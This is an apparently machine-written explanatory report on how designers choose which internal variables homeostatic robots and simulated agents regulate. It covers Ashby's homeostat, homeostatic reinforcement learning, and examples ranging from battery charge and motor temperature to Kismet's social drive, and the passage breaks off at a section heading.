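# Choosing which internal variables a homeostatic artificial agent should regulate

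## What does it mean for an agent to regulate an internal variable?

A homeostatic agent is a robot or simulated agent that acts to keep certain internal quantities, such as battery charge, temperature or damage, near preferred values. These quantities are called regulated variables, and their preferred values are called setpoints. The idea comes from physiology. Evolution determined which quantities an animal's body holds steady, but someone has to choose them for an artificial agent. For example, a designer might decide that a robot will regulate its charge and motor temperature but ignore scratches on its casing.

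### Homeostasis and essential variables

Homeostasis is the process by which a living body holds its internal conditions steady while its surroundings change. The physiologist Walter Cannon introduced the word in 1926 (*Stratodynamics*, 2026). Blood sugar is one example. In *Design for a Brain* (1952), the British cyberneticist W. Ross Ashby put its lower limit at about 0.06 per cent, below which the tissues starve, and its upper limit at about 0.18 per cent. When the level drops below roughly 0.07 per cent, the adrenal glands release adrenaline, which makes the liver turn its stores into glucose. When the level climbs too far, the pancreas secretes more insulin and the liver removes glucose from the blood. Above 0.18 per cent, the kidneys start excreting it in the urine.

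*Homeostatic medicine* (2022) describes four parts in any loop of this kind: the variable, a sensor that monitors it, a comparator that checks the reading against a specified value, and an effector that pushes the variable back. The effector can be a gland, but it can also be the whole animal, as when low blood sugar makes an animal hungry and it looks for food. Ashby saw no break between the two cases. A thirsty fish only has to swallow, while a thirsty antelope has to search, travel and find a safe way down to the river, but both are correcting the water content of their blood.

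Researchers disagree about whether the body defends one exact value. *Population correlations do not support the existence of set points* (2018) argues against set points for blood glucose and calcium. Ashby's account requires only that a variable stay within limits. Some artificial agents have a target value for a variable, while others have a permitted range.

Ashby's lasting contribution was to define which variables matter. He used the term *essential variables* for those that must stay within limits if the organism is to survive. Systolic blood pressure is one, because a man soon dies if his falls from 120 millimetres of mercury to 30, but hair length is not, because little happens to him if his hair goes from four inches to one. Essential variables are also closely linked, so a large change in one sooner or later changes the others. For example, a rat whose pulse has stopped will soon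 stop breathing and cool to room temperature.

An experimenter can find these variables without knowing any physiology by pushing each quantity far from its usual value. Some quantities drift back, while others keep diverging until the animal has become, in Ashby's words, "something very different from what it was originally". The result is a rough order of importance rather than a clean division, but that was enough for Ashby's purposes.

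The *viability zone* of an organism or machine is the set of internal states in which it can keep functioning. Ashby defines survival as staying within the limits of this zone, and behaviour as adaptive if it keeps the animal there. A grown cat behaves adaptively when it moves closer to a fire that is burning low and jumps when a coal falls out, while a kitten that walks into the fire has not yet adapted.

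An agent's regulated variables may differ from its essential variables. The agent may regulate something that has no bearing on its survival, or fail to regulate something that does. Natural selection selects against both mistakes in animals, but in a machine the designer has to notice them.

### Ashby's homeostat

Ashby also built a machine to show that a mechanism could find adaptive behaviour without anyone specifying it in detail. He completed the homeostat in March 1948, according to Battle's *A Mobile Homeostat with Three Degrees of Freedom*. It had four identical units, each with a pivoted magnet on top. Each unit sent the other three a current proportional to how far its magnet had swung from the centre. In the receiving unit, the current passed through a switch that set its direction, a potentiometer that set how much of it got through, and a coil that pushed the magnet. Depending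 on the settings, the four magnets either settled at the centre and resisted any attempt to move them, or swung out to the sides.

A second, slower loop changed the units' settings. If a magnet swung past about 45 degrees, a relay closed and a stepping switch moved that unit to the next of 25 settings, whose values Ashby had copied from a table of random numbers. Four units with 25 settings each give 390,625 combinations. The machine kept stepping through them until it reached one that held all four magnets within their limits, and it stayed there. Ashby called this property *ultrastability*.

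In one demonstration, Ashby ran a single unit that fed back into itself, then reversed a connection by hand. The magnet's deviation grew, the switch moved once, and the new setting happened to work. When he reversed the connection again, three settings failed before a fourth worked. In another test, he tied two magnets together with a glass fibre, a complication he had not thought of when he built the machine. The machine reached settings that worked with the fibre in place, but became unstable again when he removed it. Ashby compared this behaviour with that of an automatic pilot whose connections to the ailerons have been reversed. An ordinary automatic pilot would keep increasing the roll, whereas a homeostat would do so only until the deviation crossed a limit and triggered new settings.

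*Homeostatic Adaptive Networks* (Williams, 2006) treats the magnet positions as the homeostat's essential variables. This is the right reading of how the machine works, but "essential" means something different for a rat, which is harmed when its essential variables go outside their limits. In Ashby's demonstrations, the magnets repeatedly went past 45 degrees without harming the machine. The limit was simply the point at which the relay closed, and Ashby had chosen both the variables and their limits.

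Battle later put a homeostat on wheels and made light level its main essential variable, with a random change of wiring whenever the level fell too low. Some of the solutions it found looked purposeful. In one, the robot drove backwards around the lamp once every 6.7 seconds. Many others consisted of spinning on the spot, which met the robot's only standard because it kept the illumination constant. A homeostat simulated by Williams shows that an agent may also have no means of controlling the variable chosen for it. Each of its four units had to keep its output between 0.4 and 0.6. When the program could change only the connections between units, one unit in the run he describes never settled, because no input could bring its output into that range.

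The homeostat also searched in a way that would not get an antelope to the river. It changed its settings at random, and only after a variable had crossed a limit. It had no way to distinguish a setting that nearly worked from one that was far from working.

### Reinforcement learning

Most current work replaces the random search with reinforcement learning, a family of methods in which an agent learns from a numerical signal. At each step the agent is in some *state* (its situation, as far as it can observe it), takes an *action*, and receives a number, the *reward*. The learning algorithm adjusts the agent's policy, its rule for picking actions in each state, so as to raise the total reward it can expect from then on. Later rewards usually count for less. A *discount factor* $g$ between 0 and 1 multiplies the reward once for every step of delay, so the quantity to maximise is

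$$r_0 + g\,r_1 + g^2 r_2 + g^3 r_3 + \dots$$

With $g = 0.9$, a reward of 10 three steps away is worth 7.29 now.

In standard reinforcement learning, the designer decides the reward beforehand, as *Linking Homeostasis to Reinforcement Learning* (Yoshida, Sprekeler and Gutkin, 2025) points out. That is easy enough for a chess program, but nobody gives a rat a score when it finds water, so this approach doesn't explain where an animal's reward comes from.

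### Drive, and its reduction as reward

The neuroscientists Mehdi Keramati and Boris Gutkin proposed an answer in a short 2011 paper, *A Reinforcement Learning Theory for Homeostatic Regulation*, and developed it at length in 2014. The 2011 paper turned Clark Hull's old psychological theory, that a thing is rewarding because it reduces a need, into a formula. Keramati and Gutkin were studying animal behaviour, but the formula works just as well for a robot.

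Write the agent's internal state as a list of numbers, $H = (h_1, h_2, \dots, h_N)$, one for each regulated variable, and the setpoints as a matching list, $H^* = (h_1^*, h_2^*, \dots, h_N^*)$. The *drive* is a single number that measures how far apart the two are:

$$D(H) = \left( \sum_{i=1}^{N} |h_i^* - h_i|^n \right)^{1/m}$$

The exponents $n$ and $m$ are free. When both are 2, the drive is ordinary straight-line (Euclidean) distance. (The 2014 paper says this happens when both are 1, which is a slip: that would just add up the deviations.) The reward for a step is then the fall in drive over that step:

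$$r_t = D(H_t) - D(H_{t+1})$$

Reinforcement learning with a reward computed from the agent's regulated variables in this way is *homeostatic reinforcement learning*.

A robot whose charge is 30 units below its setpoint and whose temperature is 40 units off has a Euclidean drive of √(30² + 40²) = 50. If it docks and gains 30 units of charge, only the temperature error remains, so the drive falls to 40 and the reward is 10. If it then gains another 30 units, it is overcharged by 30, the drive returns to 50, and the reward for that step is −10. Extra charge stops earning reward at the setpoint, which makes this a *satiable drive*. A conventional reward of a fixed number of points per unit of charge would keep rewarding the robot for charging past the setpoint.

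The example weights a unit of charge and a unit of temperature equally, and someone has to choose that weighting too. The variables also interact. If the temperature had been right, the same 30 units of charge would have earned a reward of 30.

Because the reward depends on the agent's internal state, the agent needs access to that state to learn well. A charging dock, for example, is worth visiting when the battery is low but not when it is full. So the state given to the learning algorithm has to include both the agent's surroundings and its internal condition, which it senses through *interoception*.

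The drive formula does not include the edge of the viability zone, beyond which the agent dies. The drive rises smoothly across that edge, so a drive of 50 may be comfortable or fatal depending on where the edge lies. Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, argued that learners would keep clear of the edge anyway. They simulated 100,000 agents, each starting 30 units from the setpoint with no knowledge of which direction was better, and none strayed further than 61 units in 1,500 trials. This is only partly reassuring for an agent with a battery, which drains by itself, because the simulated internal state changed only through the agent's actions.

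An older alternative, used by Hugues Bersini in 1994, is to punish a learning agent whenever its internal state leaves a predefined viability zone. Yoshida et al. (2021), in *Embodiment Perspective of Reward Definition for Behavioural Homeostasis*, compared the homeostatic rewards from earlier studies and found that the difference in drive performed best.

### Why this reward keeps the agent near its setpoints

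An agent rewarded for *reducing* its drive will provably keep the drive low if future rewards are discounted. Without discounting, it might raise the drive first so that it could be rewarded for reducing it, as a person paid by the kilogram for losing weight might gain some first.

Write $D_0$ for the drive at the start, $D_1$ for the drive one step later, and so on. The discounted sum of rewards over an endless run is

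$$(D_0 - D_1) + g(D_1 - D_2) + g^2(D_2 - D_3) + \dots$$

Every drive after the first appears twice. $D_1$ comes in once with a minus sign and once multiplied by $g$, which leaves $-(1-g)D_1$. $D_2$ comes in as $-gD_2$ and $+g^2D_2$, which leaves $-(1-g)\,g D_2$. Collecting terms gives

$$D_0 - (1-g)\left( D_1 + gD_2 + g^2D_3 + \dots \right)$$

provided the drive does not grow without limit. The agent cannot change $D_0$, which is just where it started. As long as $g$ is below 1, the only way to make the whole expression larger is to make the bracket smaller, and the bracket is the discounted sum of all later drives. Maximising reward and minimising deviation are therefore the same problem.

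The argument fails when $g = 1$, because the intermediate drives cancel and the total reward over a run is the first drive minus the last. Compare two robots that start at a drive of 50 and reach zero in two steps, one by way of 40 and the other by way of 90. Without discounting, both earn 50. With $g = 0.9$, the first earns 10 + 0.9 × 40 = 46, and the second earns −40 + 0.9 × 90 = 41. Even if the motors burn out at a drive of 90, the undiscounted reward is the same for both plans. Similarly, if the person paid per kilogram lost regains some weight and loses it again, they break even without discounting but lose money with it.

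Keramati and Gutkin's published proposition is slightly narrower than the version above because it compares only paths that end at the setpoint, where the drive is zero. Real agents rarely end there, and a battery never stays there, so the endless version is more useful for robots. If a run stops early, at a nonzero drive, that last drive is not multiplied by the factor $(1-g)$ that shrinks all the earlier ones. With $g = 0.99$, it counts a hundred times as much as it otherwise would. A run that stops at a drive of 50 scores the same as one that stays at 50 forever.

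Because the sum includes future steps, the agent can also learn to act before anything has gone wrong. Whether it does can depend on the exponent in the drive, even if the variable and setpoint stay the same. Suppose a bell signals that the agent's temperature is about to fall by 10 units for one step. If the drive is the square of the deviation ($n = 2$, $m = 1$), doing nothing produces a total drive of 100. Warming up by 5 units beforehand produces 50, with 25 while the agent is too warm and 25 while it is too cold. This is close to an example in the 2011 paper, where the best response to a cue for cold is to shiver in advance, enough to warm up by about half the expected drop. But if the drive is the plain distance from the setpoint, warming up first produces 5 and then 5, the same total as doing nothing, and any discounting makes waiting better because the first 5 comes a step earlier.

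### What the designer has to supply

The derivation holds for any list of variables whatever. Put battery charge into $H$ and the agent will minimise deviations in battery charge. Put in the number of red objects in view, with a setpoint of three, and the algebra goes through just the same. So the mathematics guarantees that a successful learner will regulate what is on the list, and it is silent about what belongs there. Before any learning starts, a designer has to provide:

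- The variables.

- A sensor for each. The agent works from readings, and a bad reading produces bad regulation. Keramati and Gutkin explain the appeal of saccharin this way: its taste leads an animal to overestimate how much the stuff will reduce its need. Their equivalence between reward and stability holds only if such estimates are right on average.

- Rules for how each variable runs down and fills up again. On a physical robot the battery and the motors supply many of these. In a simulation the designer writes them all, and they shape behaviour a good deal. In *Planning and hierarchical behaviors in homeostatic optimal control* (2025), internal variables decay over time and the agent restores them by collecting resources; when resources were sparse, it began to plan ahead.

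- The setpoints. These are easy to move by accident. Keramati and Gutkin show that if the drive is a squared deviation and every helping of size $K$ carries a fixed bonus $T$ on top of the drive reduction, the agent behaves as though its setpoint were $T/2K$ higher. They meant this as a model of overeating, but a robot with a small extra reward for each visit to the charger would have the same trouble.

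- The function that combines the deviations into one drive. Yoshida and colleagues ask only that it have its minimum at the setpoint and rise steadily in every direction away from it, which leaves plenty of room.

The agent's possible actions and its environment's dynamics must also be specified, as in any reinforcement learning problem.

The sensors, rules, setpoints and combining function all depend on which variables the designer has chosen to regulate. *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior* (2025), which uses the same reward multiplied by a constant, argues that homeostatic parameters are not arbitrary because the agent's viability depends on them. This is plainly true of animals, but whether it is true of an artificial agent depends on what the designer put in and why. The rest of this report is about choosing the variables.

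## Which bodily variables have designers chosen for robots and simulated agents?

*Grounding Context in Embodied Cognitive Robotics* points out that a robot needs energy, intact sensors, and motors at a suitable temperature to work properly. Most designers have picked their regulated variables from roughly this list, but the same name can refer to very different variables. In one robot, "energy" is the charge in a physical battery, while in another it is a number that a program counts down as the physical battery drains separately.

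### Energy

In Bristol in 1948 and 1949, the neurophysiologist W. Grey Walter built two of the first robots that could recharge themselves, which he called tortoises. Each had a photocell, a touch switch under its shell, two motors and a simple amplifier. The robot steered towards moderate light and away from very bright light. Its hutch contained a charger and a bright lamp, so a tortoise with a full battery approached the hutch but turned away at the door. As the battery ran down, the amplifier became less sensitive and the lamp no longer repelled the tortoise, so it drove in and connected to the charger.

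The battery was real, but the tortoise had no setpoint for its charge and no separate circuit to measure it. The weakening battery changed the steering directly, and Walter had arranged the lamp to make this change useful. A tortoise too far from its hutch at the time could run flat.

Lola Cañamero's group at the University of Hertfordshire has studied robots with needs that exist only in software. Lewis and Cañamero (2016), in *Hedonic quality or reward*, gave a Nao, a small humanoid robot, an energy level and a hydration level. Each had a setpoint of 100, and the robot "died" if either reached 0. Both fell by 0.4 units per second, so a robot that started with 80 units of each had 3 minutes and 20 seconds to find food and drink. Food was a red plastic ball and drink was a green one. Each "bite" restored 10 units but did not charge the robot's physical battery, and the balls never ran out.

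Lewis and Cañamero chose two needs because that is the simplest case in which a robot has to decide between them. The strength of each motivation depended on both the deficit and what the robot could see:

$$\text{motivation} = \text{deficit} + \text{deficit} \times a \times \text{cue}$$

The cue is the apparent size of the relevant ball, and $a$ sets how strongly it affects motivation. Suppose the robot is 40 units short of energy and 50 short of water. With no ball in view, it looks for water. If it sees a food ball large enough to make $a \times \text{cue}$ equal to 0.5, its motivation to eat rises from 40 to 60 and it goes for the food instead. Lewis and Cañamero used the robot to study pleasure, which they modelled as a simulated hormone that raises $a$. They found that pleasure could help the robot stay viable, even when the hormone's release was unrelated to satisfying a need.

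Lones, Lewis and Cañamero (2017), in *A Hormone-Driven Epigenetic Mechanism for Adaptation in Autonomous Robots*, gave a wheeled Koala robot three simulated variables: energy, health and temperature. Energy fell by one unit per second from a maximum of 100 and rose when the robot came within 2 centimetres of a pink ball. A run lasted about ten minutes, so a robot that never fed would die within two minutes.

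They compared three controllers in six versions of a two-metre-square arena, with 10 or 15 runs per controller in each. The basic controller responded directly to the robot's deficits. The second added simulated hormones, and the third also let the robot's sensitivity to those hormones change with experience. Robots with the third controller started out identical but developed different habits to suit different arenas. They measured success by "comfort", the average of energy, health and 100 minus temperature. Comfort measures how well each controller regulated the chosen variables, but not whether they were the right ones to choose.

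Yoshida, Arikawa and colleagues (2024), in *Modeling long-term nutritional behaviors using deep homeostatic reinforcement learning*, simulated the body as well. Their agent was a four-legged animal with two nutrients, red and blue, which they describe as "entirely hypothetical". Each food ball supplied as much of one nutrient as the agent used in about 33 seconds. The agent died if either nutrient level went more than one unit above or below its setpoint, so overeating could kill it. Its reward was the reduction in drive, minus small penalties for tilting its body and using its motors. It learned to control its eight joints well enough to reach the food it needed.

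Yoshida and colleagues then borrowed a test from nutritional biology. They offered the trained agent only food with a fixed mix of the two nutrients, so it could not get both right. What it did depended on its metabolism:

- When the two nutrients were independent, it settled near the closest available compromise.
- When a surplus of one could make up for a shortage of the other, it ate until the surplus and the shortage were about equal.
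- When the red level stayed constant whatever the agent ate, it ate for blue alone.

Biologists have seen all three patterns in locusts. The agents had the same two variables, setpoints and reward formula, so the list of variables did not determine how they ate. Metabolism alone did not determine it either, because when the researchers kept the nutrients independent but gave blue up to 16 times the weight of red, the agent's behaviour moved towards the third pattern.

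During training, the agent learned to go for blue balls when it was short of blue nutrient. It tended to do this even in tests where every ball contained mostly red nutrient, and it ended up with far too much red.

Homeostatic reinforcement learning has also worked on a physical robot, according to the 2025 review by Yoshida and colleagues, which cites a 2024 study by Yoshida, Kanazawa and Kuniyoshi.

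### Temperature

At each step, the Koala's simulated temperature rose in proportion to the robot's wheel speed and to a number called "climate", and fell by 5 per cent of its current value. At a steady speed the temperature would level off, and doubling the climate number would halve the speed that the robot could safely sustain. The robot could cool down only by slowing down, because it had no cooling resource to find. Lones and colleagues also divided the robot's other drives by its temperature error, so a hot robot was less motivated to find food. An energy deficit of 60 gave a drive of 6 when the temperature error was 10, but only 2 when it was 30.

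Some designers include temperature because animals regulate it. In the second study of *Drive competition underlies effective allostatic orchestration* (2022), a simulated agent needed warmth and water. The warm area shrank over time, and the agent followed it consistently across 50 runs. In the first study, the agent needed security and arousal, which the researchers chose to reproduce how a rodent explores an open box. Security ran down quickly and arousal slowly, so the agent kept returning to its home corner, stayed close to the walls and occasionally crossed the middle. *Biomimetic self-regulation in intrinsically motivated robots* draws on desert lizards and combines temperature with energy, hydration, security and mating.

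In *Cognitively-inspired homeostatic architecture can balance conflicting needs in robots*, Stovold, O'Keefe and Timmis (2018) had a small wheeled Pi-Swarm robot regulate its temperature and energy. They put the charging station inside a high-temperature region, so the robot had to risk overheating to recharge. Coloured lamps marked both places, and the robot's controller, CogSis, learned to associate each colour with the internal reading that changed when the robot saw it. If charge rose under a blue light, for example, the robot would look for blue the next time it ran low. To choose between the two needs, CogSis simulated a flock of virtual agents moving between two attractors, one for charge and one for temperature. Each attractor's pull depended on the matching sensor reading, and the robot acted on whichever need drew the flock.

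A walking robot shuts down when any one of its motors gets too hot, and a motor's heating grows with the square of its torque. *From Temperature-Limited to Battery-Limited Legged Locomotion* (Ségas, Opra and colleagues, 2026) reports that an ordinary Unitree Go2, a four-legged robot, stops after about two hours of walking in a 27 °C room with charge left in its battery. To reduce overheating, several teams have added motor temperature to the reward.

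Disney's walking robot of Olaf, the snowman from *Frozen*, regulates the temperature of its neck motors. Its heavy head sits on a slim neck, and the small motors inside are covered by a costume and often overheated in early tests. Müller, Knoop and colleagues (2025), in *Olaf*, gave the learned controller the motors' temperatures as input and added a penalty to its reward. The penalty depends on how fast a neck motor is warming and how close it is to its limit of 80 °C. A motor at 75 °C can warm by about 1.6 degrees per second without penalty, at 79 °C by about 0.3, and at 80 °C not at all.

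To test this, the team had Olaf look upwards while slowly turning its head from side to side. Without the penalty, the motor that tilts the neck reached 100 °C within 40 seconds, and they stopped the run to protect it. With the penalty, Olaf continued the same routine for an hour, and the motor averaged 77.3 °C in the last minute. To keep the motor cooler, the controller brought the head closer to level as the motor neared its limit. By the end, the joints were off their intended positions by an average of 0.14 radians, or about 8 degrees.

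In *Learning Thermal-Aware Locomotion Policies for an Electrically-Actuated Quadruped Robot*, Qian, Wan and colleagues (2026) used a similar penalty on a Unitree A1, an older four-legged robot. With a 3-kilogram load at 1 metre per second, a controller trained without the penalty lasted about 7 minutes before a front knee motor overheated. The controller trained with it walked for more than 26 minutes, until the battery was empty. The runs were outdoors and the motors' starting temperatures differed between them, but the gap is large. In simulation, the new controller held the body higher and at a steeper pitch, which let the legs carry the same weight with less torque.

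The new controller also tended to walk cautiously when its motors were cool, which made slopes and stairs harder. *Learning to Balance Motor Thermal Safety and Quadrupedal Locomotion Performance* (2026) tried to reduce this problem with a second stage of training.

Learning from temperature is difficult because motors take tens of minutes to heat up, while a training episode lasts only seconds. Ségas and colleagues calculated that an extra 10 watts of heat warms a Go2 motor by only about half a degree in 20 seconds, but raises its eventual temperature by about 20 degrees. They therefore penalised the eventual temperature, which a thermal model predicts from the robot's torques and joint speeds, averaged over about a second. The penalty falls mainly on the hottest motors.

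Carrying a 5-kilogram load at 1 metre per second, the robot overheated after 19 minutes and 1.1 kilometres with a standard learned controller. With the new controller, it walked for 174 minutes and 10 kilometres before the battery ran out, and its hottest motor stayed 14 °C below the shutdown threshold. Each controller had only one run in this test, and the room was 4 °C warmer for the new one. On a factory circuit with stairs and ramps, the unloaded robot completed 47 laps with the new controller and 25 with the standard one.

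The Go2's controller never receives a temperature reading. It can still learn a gait that produces little heat because such a gait, unlike a visit to a charging dock, is useful whatever the robot's internal state. However, the controller can't slow down or rest when a motor gets hot. Ségas and colleagues plan to add a separate system that adjusts the robot's speed.

None of these three walking robots is a homeostatic agent in the full sense. Most of their reward comes from copying an animation or following a commanded speed, and temperature is one term among many. Temperature also has a permitted range rather than a setpoint, as in Ashby's account of survival, because a cold motor incurs no penalty. Youn, Kim and colleagues (2024) aim for something closer to a setpoint. They make a motor's temperature converge so that the motor behaves consistently in different conditions, and they call this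 "actuator homeostasis".

### Damage and wear

The Koala's third variable, health, stood for physical integrity. The robot had 16 infrared sensors around its body, and any sensor reading above 95 per cent of its maximum counted as contact. One sensor pressed against a wall would drain all 100 units of health in just over six seconds, and all 16 would drain them in under half a second. Blue balls, which represented medicine, restored health.

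This variable measured how close objects were, so the robot could "die" from touching a wall even if it wasn't physically damaged. Medicine also made damage work much like hunger, because when the level fell, the robot went to find a ball of the right colour. In robots with simulated hormones, strong needs released a hormone that weakened the tendency to avoid obstacles. A robot with a lot of this hormone would push through obstacles to reach a resource, regardless of the effect on its health.

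Other robots have had a signal for pain. In 2016, Johannes Kuehn and Sami Haddadin, at Leibniz University Hannover, gave a robot arm a touch-sensitive fingertip and several levels of simulated pain. Mild pain made the arm draw back and then return to its task, while severe pain made it go limp to avoid further harm. Because the signal responded to contact that might cause damage, it could help the arm protect itself without measuring the arm's condition.

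Aerospace engineers monitor the condition of aircraft parts. On many helicopters, sensors record the vibration of the gearbox and rotors, and software checks for changes that suggest wear. The results usually go to a maintenance crew, who decide what to inspect or replace, but the helicopter does not learn to fly in ways that reduce wear.

Robots also have sensors for mechanical wear and damage, according to AlphaGalileo's *A Life-Inspired Framework for More Autonomous and Adaptive AI*. However, Lee Sungwoo, first author on the research it describes, leaves how bodily damage affects an agent's attention and planning to future work.

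Damage is harder to regulate than charge or heat partly because a robot can recharge its battery and let its motors cool, but usually can't repair a cracked leg. If the reward is drive reduction, the crack lowers the reward once, when it happens, and nothing the robot does later can make up for that loss. With the Euclidean drive, the lasting damage error also shrinks the reward for charging, just as a temperature error does, so a robot that regulates damage may have less incentive to charge after an accident.

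### Image quality as an internal variable

In *A Proposal of a Homeostatic-Adaptive Control for a Robotic System*, Hernández-Sosa, Lorenzo-Navarro and colleagues (2006) chose the brightness and colour balance of a robot's camera image, which are hardly bodily variables. The robot, from the University of Las Palmas de Gran Canaria, had to follow a line on the floor under changing light. It measured how far each variable was from its target on a scale from −1 to 1, and adjusted the camera when a value fell outside the acceptable range of −0.2 to 0.2.

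The circuit included a dark tunnel, where the robot failed without this regulation. With it, the robot almost stopped there, corrected the image more often until it was usable, and then drove on. Another variable, "stress", rose when the line in view became short, slanted or off-centre, and made the robot slow down for bends.

A dark image does not harm a robot, and the image's brightness depends on the lighting as much as on the camera. Hernández-Sosa and colleagues justified the analogy with survival by saying that a vision system also has to achieve a goal in a changing environment. By that standard, almost any measure of performance could be an internal variable. They classified battery level as an external variable in the same design, because it forces the robot to cut back no matter what the controller does.

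### Why designers chose these variables

| System | Variables | Real or simulated | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grey Walter's tortoises | Battery charge | Real | Imitate lifelike behaviour with simple circuits |
| Nao, Lewis and Cañamero | Energy, hydration | Simulated | Simplest choice between two needs |
| Koala, Lones and colleagues | Energy, health, temperature | Simulated; health uses real proximity sensors | Study adaptation to different environments |
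| Pi-Swarm, Stovold and colleagues | Charge, temperature | Described as sensor readings | Balance conflicting needs |
| Four-legged agent, Yoshida and colleagues | Two nutrients | Simulated | Compare long-term feeding with that of animals |
| Olaf, Müller and colleagues | Neck motor temperature | Real | Stop the neck overheating |
| Unitree A1, Qian and colleagues | Leg motor temperatures | Real | Walk for longer under load |
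| Unitree Go2, Ségas and colleagues | Predicted leg motor temperatures | Calculated from real torques and speeds | Run out of battery before overheating |
| Las Palmas robot, Hernández-Sosa and colleagues | Image brightness, colour balance | Real | Keep vision working as the light changes |

Imitating animals makes sense when the aim is to understand them. A hydration variable can be a good choice for a model of thirst, which is judged by whether it behaves like a thirsty animal. The same variable is a poor choice for a working robot, which doesn't drink. Simulated needs are also convenient because designers can control their timing. The Nao's designers could set its needs to become fatal in minutes, whereas a Go2 can take three hours to drain its battery.

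The teams whose robots overheated learned what to regulate from what failed. Müller and colleagues put the thermal penalty on Olaf's neck because the neck was overheating. This is a little like Ashby's method of pushing each quantity away from its usual value to see which ones matter, except that the robots overheated without anyone deliberately raising their temperatures. A failure is a strong reason to include a variable, but this approach misses problems that don't show up during testing, such as a bearing that wears out over two years.

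The choice also depends on which sensors are available. Motor temperature is an easy choice on a robot that already has sensors for it, and the Koala's infrared sensors made contact a convenient stand-in for damage. But a missing sensor doesn't necessarily rule out a variable. The Go2's controller learned to keep its motors cool without reading their temperature.

Some designers chose variables that would conflict, because conflict produces interesting behaviour. The Koala heated up as it moved to find food, and the Pi-Swarm had to enter a hot area to recharge. Heat and energy did not conflict on the Go2, because both depend on torque. The gait that kept its motors cool also cut power use from 244 watts to 142. But staying cool did conflict with the robot's job. Olaf had to lower its head, and in simulation the Go2's new controller was 18 to 19 per cent worse at holding its commanded speed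 on stairs.

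## Can social contact be regulated like battery charge?

A robot can measure its battery charge, and it stops when the battery is empty. Being alone doesn't deplete any of the robot's hardware, so a designer who wants it to regulate social contact has to invent the variable, its rate of decay, its sensor and its setpoint. Designers also invented the Koala's hunger, but that variable stood in for a battery.

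### Kismet

In *Infant-like Social Interactions between a Robot and a Human Caretaker*, Breazeal and Scassellati describe Kismet, a robot head they built at MIT in the late 1990s. It had cameras in its eyes and could move its eyebrows, ears, eyelids and mouth. Kismet couldn't go and look for company, so, like a baby, it depended on people responding to its expressions.

Kismet regulated three variables: social, stimulation and fatigue. Breazeal and Scassellati call these drives, and each measures a single need. Each variable ranged from −2,000 to +2,000, with an acceptable band around the middle. When nothing happened, the social variable rose towards an extreme labelled "lonely", and the stimulation variable rose towards "bored". Seeing a face lowered the social variable, and seeing a moving object without a face lowered the stimulation variable. Too much of either pushed the variable below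 the acceptable band, to "asocial" for social and "confused" for stimulation.

The vision system rated the intensity of each stimulus from 0 to 2,000, based on its movement. A stimulus below 400 was too weak to count as an interaction. One between 400 and 1,600 brought the variable into the acceptable band and kept it there, and one above 1,600 overwhelmed the robot.

In one run, Kismet had seen no faces for a while and looked sad. An experimenter then faced it for about 50 seconds, moving her head as people do in conversation, and it began to look interested and happy. When she swayed back and forth for half a minute, the social variable fell towards −1,800, and Kismet's expression changed to disgust, then to disgust mixed with anger. The variable recovered after she turned away, but when she later stayed away for 35 seconds, Kismet entered its "lonely" state and looked sad again. A waving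 hand produced a similar pattern, except that large sweeps made Kismet look frightened rather than disgusted.

These expressions told people what to do. Sadness drew them in, while disgust and fear made them back off.

The fatigue variable rose while Kismet was awake. In one run it passed 1,600 after 95 seconds, and Kismet went to sleep. Later in the run, the experimenter kept the tired robot awake by playing with it. Kismet grew angrier until fatigue came close to its maximum and forced it to sleep anyway.

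Sleep also returned the other two variables to their acceptable bands. If people ignored Kismet for long enough, its social variable could therefore recover during sleep without any social contact. Resetting a variable in this way would not recharge a battery.

Breazeal and Scassellati wanted a robot that could learn from people as infants do, so they chose these variables to put Kismet in balance when conditions were good for learning, not to keep it running. They left the learning itself to later work.

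### A robot that learned how to find company

*Learning Behaviors by an Autonomous Social Robot with Motivations*, by Castro-González, Malfaz and colleagues at Carlos III University of Madrid, describes a robot called Maggie that learned from four needs. Its need for energy followed its battery level. Dancing relieved its boredom, and switching off the music satisfied its need for calm. The fourth need was loneliness. A stroke or a compliment set it to zero, and a hit or an insult raised it by ten units. The team included loneliness because they wanted Maggie, as a social robot, to form relationships with people.

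Maggie's reward was the change in its "wellbeing", which fell as its needs rose. This is close to drive reduction, except that Castro-González and colleagues sped up learning by multiplying the reward whenever an action reduced the most urgent need. If the multiplier is 3, the robot loses 10 units of reward when a need grows by 10, but gains 30 when it removes those 10 units once the need is urgent. The robot can therefore gain reward overall by neglecting a need first, even when future rewards are discounted.

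Maggie learned from about 700 actions during more than seven hours across two days. Two people took turns visiting it, one who was always kind and one who occasionally hit or insulted it. When loneliness was its most urgent need, the actions with the highest learned values were interacting with the kind visitor (47.8) and with the other one (42.9). Staying plugged in at the charger (26.0) and idling beside the music player when it was off (20.5) ranked next.

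Neither of these last two actions reduces loneliness directly. But people had rarely come close while Maggie was dancing or driving around, so it learned to keep still and wait for them, which nobody had programmed it to do.

Maggie could switch on the music and dance at any time, but it could not make anyone visit. When it had no urgent need, it tended to charge its battery or dance, and Castro-González and colleagues describe it as "dance-aholic".

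### Do animals have a social setpoint?

Liu, Rahman and colleagues (2025), in *A hypothalamic circuit underlying the dynamic control of social homeostasis*, separated adult female mice from their sisters for up to five days, then reunited them and measured how much they interacted over ten minutes. Mice from all six strains tested interacted more after isolation, and the effect grew with time alone, levelling off at about five days. One hour together was enough to satisfy the need built up over five days.

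The researchers also recorded neurons in the hypothalamus, a brain region that helps control hunger and thirst. One group was active when a mouse was alone and inactive when it had company. A second group, which inhibits the first, showed the opposite pattern. When the researchers used light to activate the first group in mice that already had company, the mice sought more contact. They also avoided the chamber where this happened, which suggests that it was unpleasant. Activating these neurons for longer before a reunion led to more interaction afterwards, and suppressing them in isolated mice reduced it.

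Catherine Dulac, who led the study, compares this system to the "counter" that signals how much food, sleep or water an animal needs (*Soft touch quells loneliness in mice*, The Transmitter). *Neural Circuits of Social and Physiological Needs* (Dulac, 2025) describes growing evidence that social interaction is a basic need in humans too.

The experiments are good evidence that mice have a social need that builds up in isolation and falls with company. They are weaker evidence for a setpoint because they tested the effects of too little company but not of too much, so they have no equivalent of Kismet's "asocial" state. Many of the tests used only 4 to 12 mice, and strains differed widely in how strongly they responded to isolation, so there is no standard value for a designer to copy.

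Living in groups protects many animals from predators and saves energy, so a mouse that seeks company is more likely to survive. In Ashby's terms, company affects the mouse's essential variables. It affects a robot's essential variables only if people do something for the robot, such as charging or repairing it. Even then, the designer could have the robot regulate its charge and let it learn that people are useful.

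### What does a contact sensor measure?

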